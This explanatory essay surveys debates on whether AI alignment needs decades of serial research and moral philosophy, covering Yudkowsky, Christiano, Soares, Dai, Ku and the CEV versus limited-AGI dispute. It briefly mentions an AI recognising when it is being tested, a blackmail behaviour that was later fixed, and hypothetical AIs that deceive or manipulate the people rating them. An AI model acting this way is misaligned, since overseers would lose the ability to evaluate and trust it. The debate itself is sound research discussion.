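Yudkowsky expected people to reply that economic growth also pays for friendliness research and produces more geniuses to do it. He answered that growth also pays for other AI research, which some of those geniuses will do. He wanted more time, and said he would prefer unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035. He was asking whether a well-meaning person should seize or avoid chances to speed up growth. He didn't propose holding back the economy, which he thought would be risky and have very little effect.

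He thought most of the work that had to be done in sequence was figuring out how an AI could rewrite itself without losing its goals, with value loading second. One commenter expected the reverse, reasoning that self-modification was a technical problem and the world has plenty of technical talent to recruit, whereas value loading was more philosophical and there is much less untapped philosophical talent.

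### One argument at 1% and at 50%

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky's conclusion needs five claims to be true together:

1. The future depends mainly on whether people build a friendly or an unfriendly AI.
2. They will build one fairly soon, and the relevant research has begun.
3. Which kind they build depends mainly on whether a theory of goal stability is ready.
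4. What makes that theory hard to produce, compared with the work on unfriendly AI, is mainly its serial depth.
5. A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how much of the AI work happens in parallel.

Christiano didn't see how anyone could defend giving any of these five claims a probability above 1/2, and he put the chance that all five are true below 1%. (Five independent claims at exactly 1/2 would all be true about 3% of the time, so he must have thought some were less likely than 1/2.) He guessed that even if all five were true, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future about 0.002% worse. With a 1% chance that they are all true, the expected harm is 0.00002%. He thought growth did far more good than this just by reducing the risk of war.

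Yudkowsky put the odds of the first claim at 5:1 or 10:1 in favor. He thought the second was irrelevant, because even 80 years wouldn't be long enough for him to relax. He merged the third and fourth into the claim that Friendly AI contains problems that need insight and are hard to divide among many people. He gave this claim odds between 2:1 and 4:1, and the fifth 10:1 or better. He didn't multiply these figures, but if each one assumes that the earlier claims are true, the combined probability is about 50% with the lower odds (5/6 × 2/3 × 10/11) and about 66% with the higher ones (10/11 × 4/5 × 10/11).

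He accused Christiano of an "unpacking fallacy". Anyone can make a moon landing look impossible, he said, by listing everything that allegedly has to happen first and multiplying the probabilities. Some items on such a list are unnecessary, and the list leaves out other routes to the same result. People also tend to forget, when they assign the probabilities, that later items become much more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

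In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported a related effect. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". Unpacking an event into alternatives raised the estimates, whereas Yudkowsky was complaining about lists of requirements, which lower them. The experiments also show only that people answer inconsistently, not which answer is better, so they can't settle whether Christiano was right to unpack the argument.

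Christiano denied that there was a fallacy. He argued that Yudkowsky had described one specific way in which growth could do harm, and that most specific stories about the future are false. Unlikely things do happen, but that is no more reason to expect a particular story to come true than to expect a particular lottery ticket to win. The negation of Yudkowsky's story covers every other way events could go, and in some of those more researchers would help. Christiano compared the problem to a dam that is safe only if its engineers understand it before they build it. Nobody would expect extra engineers to make it less likely that the dam is understood in time.

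The dam comparison works if one organization controls the schedule. If several rivals are building dams on the same river, extra engineers might also lead one of them to build sooner, without waiting to understand the problem. Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how fast the transition would be. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that one AI would improve itself so fast that it outran the rest of the world, while Christiano thought that fairly unlikely. In a slower transition, peace, education and good government have more chances to affect the outcome, and growth may help with all of them.

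Most of the five claims don't matter for the alignment timeline. The research could take decades whether or not growth is good and whether or not a 1% boost has any effect. The merged claim is the one that matters. Yudkowsky called it the main weak point of his argument and gave it a probability of 67% to 80%. Christiano gave each half of it at most 50%, so he can't have given the whole claim more than that. They were therefore much closer on this point than their totals suggest. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the claim implies only that Friendly AI needs more serial time than unfriendly AI, not how much more.

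### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the argument with numbers in 2022. He was answering researchers who said their work was good on balance because, although it advanced capability, it advanced alignment more. In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. That could mean 180 people working for 5 years or, more realistically, 1,800 people working for 10 years, with 10% of them doing the job correctly half the time (1,800 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 900). The other 100 person-years form four chunks, each requiring 25 years of sequential work.

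Different people can work on the four chunks at once, so the shortest possible project takes 25 years rather than 100. One person working alone would need 1,000 years, so a large enough staff can finish 40 times as fast, but adding more people beyond that doesn't shorten the project.

Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, so alignment can finish with a year to spare. A capability researcher offers an advance that completes all 900 years of the parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. AGI will then arrive in 24 years, a year before the serial work is finished. The project did not need this help, because 180 people could have done the parallel work in any 5 of the 26 years.

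This result depends heavily on the dates. If AGI is 40 years away, losing two years does no harm in the model, and if it is 10 years away, the project is too late either way. Nobody knows the date, so suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chance that it takes more than 25 years is 25/40, or 62.5%. Bringing every date forward by two years lowers the chance to 23/40, or 57.5%. Five percentage points is a lot to lose when the stakes are this high, but it doesn't guarantee failure, and some parallel work could be worth that loss if nobody would otherwise do it in time.

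Soares's clearest example of parallel work is the study of the first artificial minds. With good tools for seeing inside such a mind, a very large number of people could each examine a different part, although he doubted this would work out in practice. He thought that, as a rule of thumb, the closer alignment work is to observing how current systems behave, the more people can do it at once.

His examples of serial work are developing theories of minds and of optimization, and finding the right concepts for them. He compares this work to Einstein's development of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. He finds it hard to imagine either happening without someone withdrawing for several years to rework the basic ideas.

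He also thinks that technical fields often have to train a generation in slightly wrong concepts before anyone can replace those concepts. The new generation learns enough technique to see the problem clearly and is young enough to approach it from a different angle. He sees this pattern in the history of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment has to go through it three times, five years won't be enough, no matter how many people join the field. He called even 25 years optimistic. One commenter similarly estimated that demanding new fields take 30 to 40 years to mature. He put alignment's age at 10 to 15 years and said it had another 25 to 35 to go, though his own figures leave 15 to 30. The estimates of "decades" are based on these readings of history, which are much rougher than the numbers in the model make them look.

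Soares also argued from his experience of the field that leading alignment researchers don't "stack". Having four times as many doesn't get the work done in a quarter of the time, because each person with strong ideas starts a new line of work. Christiano's research doesn't speed up Yudkowsky's, for example. A like-minded partner and good support staff might double one researcher's speed. But if every line of work would take 30 years to succeed, starting ten of them would still mean waiting 30 years.

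Soares admits that real lines of work differ in length, so pursuing several at once helps somewhat. Suppose each one takes between 20 and 60 years, with every length equally likely. On average, a single line of work takes 40 years, the shortest of three takes 30, and the shortest of nine takes 24. Adding more lines of work can't bring the time below 20 years.

### Ways to shorten the chain

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that economic growth should make research less parallel. If the economy grows but the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime, as if time had slowed down. One researcher can then do in sequence work that would otherwise be split among several, each of whom would have to learn the field from scratch. Even self-driving cars help, by giving researchers more time to think.

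On Soares's numbers, if growth makes everyone 10% more productive, the 25-year chunks take 22.7 years, AGI arrives in 23.6 years instead of 26, and alignment still finishes first. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires growth to speed up AI research more than it speeds up the thinking of alignment researchers. Grace says this could be true but isn't obvious and needs its own argument. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined that the economic development of 1913 to 2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that the world had reached the same level in 2003. He would expect friendliness research to be worse off for the lost decade. Grace's reasoning suggests that people would have done about as much thinking in the shorter time.

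Others have argued that institutions can make serial work parallel. One commenter gave the example of peer review, which lets mathematicians rely on each other's results without checking every proof, and said that such institutions had already helped people explore new areas of mathematics quickly. A 2023 forum thread, *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, collected proposals for alignment. Helpers could cook for the researchers and mow their lawns. Tutors could answer questions that would otherwise take days of reading. Funders could set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and hope that about 1% pay off.

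The first two proposals shorten the chain a little by making each researcher faster. The third mostly allows more attempts, which can't reduce the time below the 20-year minimum in the example above. But the person who proposed the teams also gave an estimate that weakens Soares's point about stacking. He put the odds that two competent researchers share a way of seeing a new problem, and get on well enough to speed each other up, at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. At those odds, ten researchers form only 45 pairs and probably include no match. A thousand researchers form 499,500 pairs, which should include roughly 500 to 2,500 matches. Soares's observation might therefore apply to a very small field but not to a large one.

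Another objection is that nobody knows in advance which work belongs in the sequence. Soares's advice to protect serial time above all is best if people can already tell which theoretical problems matter, but they may need parallel work to find out. Some serial work may also be impossible until more capable systems exist. One commenter gave an example from image recognition, where people can make little sense of what small networks trained on handwritten digits have learned, but can mostly interpret the features in much deeper networks trained on photographs. If researchers had waited to fully understand the small networks before building larger ones, they might have waited a long time for nothing.

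Soares rejects the general form of this argument, that alignment will be easier once people have a real artificial mind to study. He agrees that many more researchers would then work on the problem, but expects only a handful of years between a rudimentary AGI and a dangerous one. He argues that a careful developer couldn't simply stop at the rudimentary stage to think, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, AI researchers publish most of their important ideas, and computer security is poor.

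### From philosophy to engineering

Soares took his historical examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are among the most serial kinds of human work. A critic pointed out that engineering is much more parallel, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. A defender of Soares replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once somebody finds the right framework, many engineers can work on it at once.

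Luke Muehlhauser, Soares's predecessor at MIRI, had described this path in MIRI's 2013 *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. His main example is causality. For centuries, philosophers wondered how anyone can learn what causes what, and some thought it was impossible without experiments. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data alone. Engineers then used the mathematics to write software that infers causes in seconds.

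Muehlhauser placed each part of the Friendly AI problem somewhere on the same path. Most of what people wanted from a Friendly AI, such as leaving room for moral progress, was still philosophy. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality" had moved further. It holds that players who know they reason alike should cooperate because they will all reach the same decision. About thirty years after Hofstadter published it, participants in MIRI workshops had turned most of it into mathematics, building on earlier work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz.

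Muehlhauser thinks people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. His example is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For subtle reasons, it doesn't solve the problem of how to learn from experience, though some very able people said it did. A similar mistake in the first self-improving AGI could be fatal. He quotes Bostrom's description of this work as "philosophy with a deadline".

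The history of causality supports Muehlhauser's order of events but is weak evidence of how long the early stages have to take. The steps took centuries partly because few people were working on them. A commenter pointed out that the geneticist Sewall Wright belongs in the mathematical stage too, because he had basically solved the problem for linear relationships. Wright did that in the 1920s, about seventy years before Pearl's breakthrough. Later researchers may have needed some of that time to develop other mathematics, but for much of it, most statisticians ignored his method. To show from this history that alignment needs decades of serial time, one would need evidence beyond the dates that the steps couldn't have followed one another faster with more people paying attention.

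Wartime research doesn't clearly support the critic either. NCpedia's *The Science and Technology of World War II* notes that penicillin, a standard example of what a large, urgent effort can do, was not invented during the war. Alexander Fleming had discovered it in 1928, and the war brought mass production. The example shows that many people can speed up the engineering stage, a point Muehlhauser and Soares both accept.

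The airplane is a harder case for them. According to the National Academies' *What Has Engineering Research Done?*, the Wright brothers built a flyable, controllable machine before anyone had an aerodynamic theory good enough to design its wings or propellers. They used wind tunnels and glider flights to find out what worked, and theory and further research came later. If alignment is like this, developers could make AGI safe enough by trial and correction, and the project would not need most of the 25-year chunks. That depends on whether developers can use early tests to predict how a much more capable system will behave. The Wrights' gliders were a good guide to how their airplane would behave. Tests are a less reliable guide to the behavior of an AI that recognizes them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did.

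### Whether scaling has confirmed the argument

As part of his argument, Yudkowsky forecast that people could reach AGI by cobbling parts together and adding computing power. Others at the time expected much the same. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) thought the fastest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The participant added that somebody who thought about safety from the beginning would build something very different.

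People disagree about what counts as AGI, but the most capable systems did come from machine learning on a huge scale. Developers trained broadly similar networks on more data with more computing power, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had designed by hand. Developers didn't need a theory of minds to do this, which is good evidence that capability can advance quickly without deep understanding and that computing power contributes a lot to that progress.

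The forecast was less accurate about the parts, because developers didn't need to join thousands of narrow programs. One general way of training produced systems that can write, program and do mathematics. It also isn't clear how much of the progress came from scale and how much from ideas that had to come in order. For instance, the network design behind modern language models dates from 2017, and it's unclear whether more money in 2013 would have produced it sooner.

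Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that capability research also has steps that must be done in sequence. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over. Training an AI system likewise involves computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips. A million researchers would also have to combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work.

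How much research a field can use at once therefore depends on the tools for dividing work and combining the results, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. He thinks these tools have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers and equipment held technology back more than the tools did. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a field that speeds up when it gets more money. But if AI systems take over the research and the supply of researchers grows enormously, the tools could become the limit. Depending on how fast they improve, AI progress could then accelerate as fast as the usual models predict, accelerate more slowly, or settle into steady growth at a higher rate.

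Trammell says that almost no one has measured this. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period and seeing when extra agents mostly duplicate work. Researchers could run the same experiment on an alignment problem and a capability problem, and compare how much each benefits from more agents. That would test Yudkowsky's comparison more directly than the history of physics does, but only for problems that people already know how to state. The serial work Soares has in mind is largely to find out what the problems are.

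So the success of scaling supports what Yudkowsky said about capability, but it leaves open whether alignment needs a long chain of insights. One commenter found Soares's argument convincing only if success requires a comprehensive theory of alignment. A "craft" of alignment might need much less serial time. It would consist of methods that work well enough on systems of a certain capability, without anyone fully understanding why. Fixing the blackmail behavior in a few months was work of this kind.

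Even people who would settle for much less than perfection can expect a long chain of research. In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept any method that let an AGI carry out one pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This is close to task-limited alignment, with a very low standard of safety, and he still thought the field wasn't on course to meet it. He and Soares expect even this target to require a better understanding of how to aim a mind at a goal. If they're wrong and a craft is enough for this target, a limited AGI could become safe to use much earlier, though the 25-year chunks of research could still delay full alignment with human values.

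## The case that human values are not yet understood well enough

Full alignment could also take decades because nobody can yet specify human values precisely enough for a machine to use. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thought value loading would be harder than safe self-modification, and he gave two reasons in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). One was the shortage of philosophical talent. The other was that people can't avoid value loading, whereas they might avoid the problem of self-modification. An AI that doesn't know how to rewrite itself safely could leave its own code alone and design a completely new AI, loading its values into that one by the method its makers had used. It might need to do this only a few times.

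Dai illustrated the shortage of effort with invented numbers. In the example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and each year people do 10 units of work on unfriendly AI and 1 on Friendly AI. Unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years, when Friendly AI is 5% finished. Friendly AI is late because few people work on it, even if the work can be divided perfectly among them. A participant in a later forum discussion guessed that about 50 philosophers engage with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. This suggests that few philosophers are involved, but it doesn't show how many could be if somebody paid them.

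### What researchers would need to know

More computing power wouldn't solve the problem by itself. *New year, new research agenda post*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, claims that nobody could write a satisfactory program for learning human values, even for an infinitely fast computer, because nobody knows what some parts of the program should do.

One unknown is what counts as a value in a brain. You can predict a smoker's behavior well by assuming that he wants cigarettes. But he may want other people to see his craving as an addiction rather than something he really wants. Both descriptions fit what he does, so a program that learns values from behavior needs some other basis for choosing between them.

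Steiner sketches a program that generates a huge number of models of the world, each of which includes a guess about what people value. It scores the models on how simple they are, how well they predict events, and how well they fit examples that people have labeled as good. It uses the best models to rate possible plans. Then it looks for people's preferences about the modeling itself, such as the smoker's, adjusts its scoring rules slightly to respect them, and starts again. Steiner lists the parts of this design that he doesn't know how to make work, including which preferences the program should treat as biases from the start and how it should combine models that divide up the world differently.

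Existing methods get around these gaps by making assumptions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI infers a person's goals from her behavior, but someone must first specify exactly how she makes mistakes. Delegative reinforcement learning hands risky decisions to a human supervisor and assumes the supervisor never does anything irreversibly harmful. A language model that imitates what people write about values needs neither assumption, but it treats whatever people would say as what they value. For example, it might reject the right steps toward a cure for cancer because people wouldn't recognize them as right.

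False assumptions about people can be dangerous when an AI acts on them. If an AI assumes that people can't be manipulated, and people give high ratings to a future in which it deceives them, it will conclude that they love being deceived.

Combining the values of different people is a separate problem, and the answer can depend on details that seem trivial. Suppose five people choose between A and B, and an option gets one point each time somebody ranks it above another option. Three people prefer A and two prefer B, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Now suppose B is split into two nearly identical versions, B1 and B2, and everyone slightly prefers B1. The three people who prefer A rank the options A, B1, B2, and the other two rank them B1, B2, A. A gets 6 points, B1 gets 7 and B2 gets 2, so B1 wins, although the same three people still prefer A to either version of B. Other voting rules avoid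 this fault but have other faults.

It's also unclear what would count as moral progress. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses the argument that evolution undermines our moral beliefs. Natural selection favored attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and have children, whether or not those attitudes were correct. If there are moral facts independent of our attitudes, an AI that carefully extrapolates those attitudes might only be refining a bias. Their origin is much less of a problem if people construct morality from their own attitudes. Dale and Saad think such arguments make it hard even to state the alignment problem, and they favor a parliamentary approach, which gives weight to several moral views.

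Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, proposes to turn part of this dispute into research on AI systems. He treats human moral reasoning as a compressed version of a much larger space of moral distinctions, biased toward survival. He recasts moral realism, the view that there are independent moral facts, as a search for stable features. Researchers might look for these features using texts from many cultures and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. This might show which moral distinctions a network has learned. But all cultures share the same evolutionary history, so a feature found in all of them could be a moral truth or a bias common to the species.

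*Re-aligning value alignment*, a chapter on metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true), argues that regulation doesn't make up for this lack of understanding. It says that developers design AI systems for limited moral settings, and that rules such as the EU's AI Act rely on applied ethics and market reasoning and have little to offer on deeper questions. A hiring program can meet the law's standards of fairness even if its makers have no view about moral progress, but an AGI that acts on its own for centuries would need such a view.

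### Telling a good argument from a persuasive one

An AI could help with all these questions if people could trust its philosophical reasoning. People can check a mathematical proof line by line even if they could never have found it themselves, but philosophy has no comparable procedure. If an AI produced a long argument that a certain kind of digital mind has no moral standing, and nobody could find a mistake in it, the argument might be sound, or the AI might be very good at persuading people.

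Dai calls the missing subject metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works and makes progress. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions correctly, and that people find these questions hard. He originally saw three ways to get them answered. People could answer the important ones in advance and program the answers into the AI, understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program that, or have the AI learn philosophical reasoning from them.

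Waiting for people to answer everything in advance looks hopeless on any AGI timeline now under discussion. Philosophers have long worried that they rarely agree on the central questions, although they dispute the extent of their disagreement. Learning from people is the route closest to current practice, and it's also the one persuasion can corrupt most, because training that rewards arguments people accept also rewards persuasive but unsound ones. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether the philosophical and strategic competence of AI systems will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can't score wisdom or moral judgment the way they score code.

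Dai sets a very high standard. In a comment about how society could get into a position to reach a good future, he asked for an account of the right way to reflect on values, one so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. He added that people hold moral views partly to win status, and that they rarely discuss this because admitting it lowers their status. He has also warned people against trusting their own metaethical ideas enough to build important systems that depend on them.

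One critic, replying to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", since thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. That is a fair complaint about it as a research program. Nobody has divided it into steps, so nobody can say how long it would take. Universal agreement may also be unnecessary, since scientists make progress without agreeing on why they should expect the future to resemble the past. But scientists catch many of their mistakes through experiments, and it's unclear how anyone would catch an AI's mistakes about ethics.

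### June Ku's formal scheme

In 2019, June Ku, who has a background in philosophy and programming, published an unusually detailed attempt to turn these questions into mathematics. She wrote it as a computer program, available at metaethical.ai, and describes it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. She assumed unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult human brain in it. These assumptions set aside the engineering problems, which would be all that remained if she solved the philosophical ones.

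The program first works out what each brain believes and wants by looking for a decision algorithm, a set of beliefs and preferences with rules for acting on them, that the brain can be said to carry out. The program can let the brain run physically and translate the result into a decision, or translate the brain's present state into beliefs and preferences and calculate the decision from those. An algorithm passes only if both routes always give the same decision. The program ranks the algorithms that pass by how compactly they summarize the brain's behavior, how much of it they explain, how coherent they make the person's beliefs, and how sensible they make her choices.

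It then works out what the beliefs and preferences are about. The simplest mental states refer only to a sensation. More complicated ones combine these through logic and causation, as in "whatever causes this sensation". This allows preferences to concern the world outside the brain, so a person can want her friend to be well, not just want to feel that he is.

The next step is extrapolation. People have what Ku calls higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to value and how to decide. For example, a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. The program simulates every way the person could develop and gives more weight to the versions of her that best meet her higher-order standards. It gives less weight to versions that are unlikely, or whose values changed for unrelated reasons such as noise or mere association, because such values are more like a stranger's. It combines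 all the versions into what Ku calls the person's rational utility function.

Finally, the program restates people's rational utility functions in terms of events in the world so that it can compare them. It then combines them using a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one ranking. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku compares the result to a center of gravity among the utility functions. The AI's goal is to bring about outcomes that rank highly.

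A goal like this is attractive because it could remain safe at any level of capability. *formal alignment* surveys proposals for goals that would have good results no matter what system maximized them. Training methods that work on today's models are not guaranteed to work on stronger ones.

Even the mathematics of Ku's scheme is unfinished. One of its quantities, Kolmogorov complexity, can't be computed exactly, though she thinks an approximation would be enough. Computing the rest could take an astronomically long time. Current computers can't run code meant for an infinitely powerful machine, so she had written automated tests for only about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones.

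A reader also noticed that Ku's social ranking doesn't cover risk. Knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C doesn't settle whether B is better than an even chance of A or C. If A is worth 100 and C is worth 0, B is better than the gamble if it's worth 90 and worse if it's worth 10. Ku agreed that she would have to rank gambles as well as outcomes. The same reader pointed out that the compromise depends on which outcomes the program counts as the same, as in the example with B1 and B2. Ku replied that the first version assumes the program already has the right way of dividing up the world.

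The philosophical objections are harder to fix. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* worried that the scheme relies on strong metaethical assumptions. He asked what it would do if many people were competing for status in ways that made them want to freeze their moral views and stop reflecting. Ku answered that it follows only the lines of reasoning that meet people's own higher-order standards, so it excludes biases and status games. She considered this an advantage over an earlier proposal by Christiano that simulates whole people, including their biases. But someone may sincerely hold, as a higher-order standard, that a good person never reconsiders his faith, and it's unclear whether the program should respect that standard or treat it as a distortion.

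Another commenter questioned whether a brain alone contains enough information to settle what a person wants. The same thermostat switch can control a heater or an air conditioner, so nobody can tell from the switch alone whether it is meant to warm or cool the room. Ku replied that a brain's own reasoning about causes makes some interpretations better explanations of its behavior than others. The commenter then asked who the explanation has to be better for. A being that could track every atom would predict the person perfectly without mentioning wants. So somebody has to choose what kind of explanation to use before the AI can look for the best one.

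Hambly and Yeo (2025), in *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology*, oppose the idea that a theory of what moral words refer to can justify conclusions about right and wrong. If they're right, Ku's program could be correct about what people mean by "ought" and still not establish what an AGI ought to do. Although a precise program can still be wrong, Ku's is valuable because it's definite enough for a reader to find a specific fault and for Ku to plan a repair, which is rare progress in this subject.

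### A limited AGI first, or CEV at once

Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Mitchell Porter, a longtime participant in these forums, debated Ku's scheme and the whole timetable in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). Bensinger eventually wants an AGI fully aligned with human values. He expects this to take decades of experience with working AGI, because the early systems will have bugs and limitations. He also expects it to take "subjective centuries" of progress on how brains encode morality and how moral reasoning works.

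Subjective time is time as the thinker experiences it. Bensinger thinks fast computer emulations of human brains might do all of this reflection in a few calendar years. If they ran 100 times as fast as a person, 300 subjective years would take 3 calendar years. He therefore estimates that the philosophy needs a very large amount of thinking, but it might not take many calendar years.

He had no confidence that the thinking would be finished before AGI, which he thought might be 8 or 25 years away. He said he could imagine endorsing a plan to work out CEV first if he were confident that AGI was at least 200 years away. He therefore wanted developers to first build a task-limited AGI and use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AGI. People could then take as long as they needed over CEV. Otherwise, they would have little time. Yudkowsky expected that, even if things went well,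 AGI would stay in the hands of a few groups for between 3 months and 2 years before it spread too widely to control.

Porter called the claim that CEV needs decades "just a guess". He thought Ku's scheme was extremely promising and that nobody knew how quickly a serious effort to fill it in might succeed. He also expected AI to help with the theory. He predicted that people would work out CEV relatively quickly or not at all.

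He is right that it's a guess. Bensinger gave reasons to think the problem is hard, but no calculation to support an estimate of decades or centuries. Porter's optimism has no better basis. An unfinished scheme doesn't show how much work remains, and he admitted he didn't know of anyone refining it.

Bensinger agreed that AI would help, and said this was why he spoke of subjective decades or centuries instead of millennia. But he thought people would have to align the AI first. He wasn't reassured by the idea of unaligned systems producing plausible arguments about how to implement CEV. This is Dai's worry about persuasion, applied to a case where accepting one mistake could do permanent harm.

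Porter also objected to the interim period, arguing that whoever used a limited AGI to prevent all others would in effect be a world government, with no settled idea of how to govern and a great temptation to use the AGI for other purposes. Porter added that controlling one kind of computer chip wouldn't work forever, because people can compute in other ways. Bensinger accepted that the period would be fragile, but answered that an AGI rushed straight into implementing CEV would also take control of the world's future, leaving less time to choose a direction. He added that if CEV turned out to be easy, people could go ahead with it soon after using a limited AGI.

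Yudkowsky also ruled out CEV as a first target. In the same discussion he called it a luxury, since he expected developers to fail even at the strawberry task. He thought CEV would be much harder because it depends on what people would want in situations far outside those available for training. Developers have to train the AI while it's still weak enough to be safe, and it can affect only a limited range of situations at that stage. They also can't settle what people want by measuring it, because a powerful enough AI can fool the people who rate it, or physically take them apart.

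Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, suspected that human values might be easier to specify than a limited task. The goal of a given agent may have a short mathematical definition, while "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" doesn't seem to have one, because "undesirable" covers so much. Her proposal has the AI look for agents among the processes that were running before it was switched on and infer their goals from those, so taking people apart afterward wouldn't change the answer. Yudkowsky replied that if humans had a utility function and we knew what it was, we wouldn't need CEV.

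Bensinger conceded that the limited task might not be easier in every way, but he couldn't see anyone getting CEV to work within a year or two of the first AGI. He also thought a nearly correct CEV could do more harm than a nearly correct limited AGI, because an AI that models people in detail might cause great suffering by mistake. Kosoy could imagine an AI noticing that people don't want to die and preserving them forever without sensation, but she thought such outcomes unlikely.

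### Deferring to people instead

A commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* suggested that people might need to solve much less philosophy for a fairly good future than for the best possible one. The obvious way to take advantage of this is to build an AI that defers to people. In a later discussion with Dai, another person predicted that an aligned AI would probably be a corrigible assistant, one that accepts correction and has no philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on. People could then take as long as they liked to work on ethics with its help.

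This seriously challenges the view that a safe AGI must wait for philosophy. The older argument for answering the hard questions before building an AGI assumed that building it would make the answers permanent, which a deferential AGI doesn't do. People have also governed themselves tolerably well for long periods without agreeing on what makes anything valuable.

But somebody has to specify what deference means. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher in the 2022 discussion, doubted that anyone could do this without a lot of information about human values, since the AI has to know whom to defer to and which changes to the world people care about. He argued that an AI with the right values would already accept correction to the extent that people want it to, so getting the values right might be enough.

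Bensinger hoped to need less information by restricting what the AI thinks about, for example to structures smaller than 10 micrometers or to the contents of one small volume of space. Wentworth objected that the AI could still harm the parts of the world it ignored. An AI that built tiny machines inside a one-meter cube might release as much heat into its surroundings as a nuclear weapon. Bensinger replied that he meant a system only slightly more capable than people, in a sealed cube somewhere like Antarctica, with operators watching for waste. That would remove many of the dangers, but he said he didn't know what research would give developers this kind of control over an AI's thoughts.

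Advice causes a subtler difficulty. Suppose someone asks an AI whether to leave her religion. If the AI can predict how each answer will affect her, then choosing an answer partly means choosing what she will believe. Telling it not to manipulate her doesn't settle which answer to give. As Steiner points out, when people call an influence manipulation, they are refusing to endorse some of the preferences it brings out in them, so the AI needs some idea of which influences she would endorse. In an earlier essay, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai raised the related concern that AI systems might corrupt human values, by accident or on purpose. If that happens, an AI could defer perfectly to people whose judgment it has already damaged.

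Deference also leaves open who gives the orders. One critic compared the plan to a set of nesting dolls, because whatever group controls the obedient AI must then be aligned too. A good constitution might help, but writing one means deciding whose values count and how they may change.

These arguments don't show that deference needs a finished theory of ethics. People can recognize flagrant manipulation without being able to define it, and language models can already recognize much of it. A rough understanding might be enough for an AI that does limited jobs, doesn't search very hard for ways to influence people, and works for operators who answer to others. It's much less likely to be enough for a superintelligence that advises all of humanity for a thousand years. The philosophical difficulty is therefore a strong reason to expect CEV to take a long time, but a weaker reason to expect that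 safe use of a limited AGI is far off.

Among people who agree that the philosophy is hard, some would rather wait for capable AI systems and use them to work on it. Dai prefers to pause AI development because he doubts that people will be able to tell whether the systems' answers are right.

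## The case that safety adds years and that some mistakes cannot be repeated

Alignment might add years to an AGI project for ordinary engineering reasons, even if the project doesn't have to wait for a deep theory or settle moral philosophy. Yudkowsky argued this in Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, written for people who accepted the orthogonality thesis but doubted that an aligned AGI would take much longer to build than an unaligned one.

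Yudkowsky compares two projects that have the same ideas about capability and similar computing power. One hurries where it can, but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of building an aligned advanced AI. The other takes every shortcut and builds a superintelligence that is neither aligned nor limited in what it does. He claims that the careful project will normally need at least 50% or two years more serial time, whichever is less.

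If the careless project takes one year, the careful one therefore needs at least 18 months. If the careless one takes four years, the careful one needs at least six, and if it takes 20, the careful one needs at least 22, only 10% more. These delays are far shorter than Soares's 25-year chunks of research, and someone who expects alignment to take only years can accept them.

Even so, two extra years would matter in a race, because a careful developer that starts level with a careless one would finish second. In 2022, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world with AGI, five others will be able to as well.

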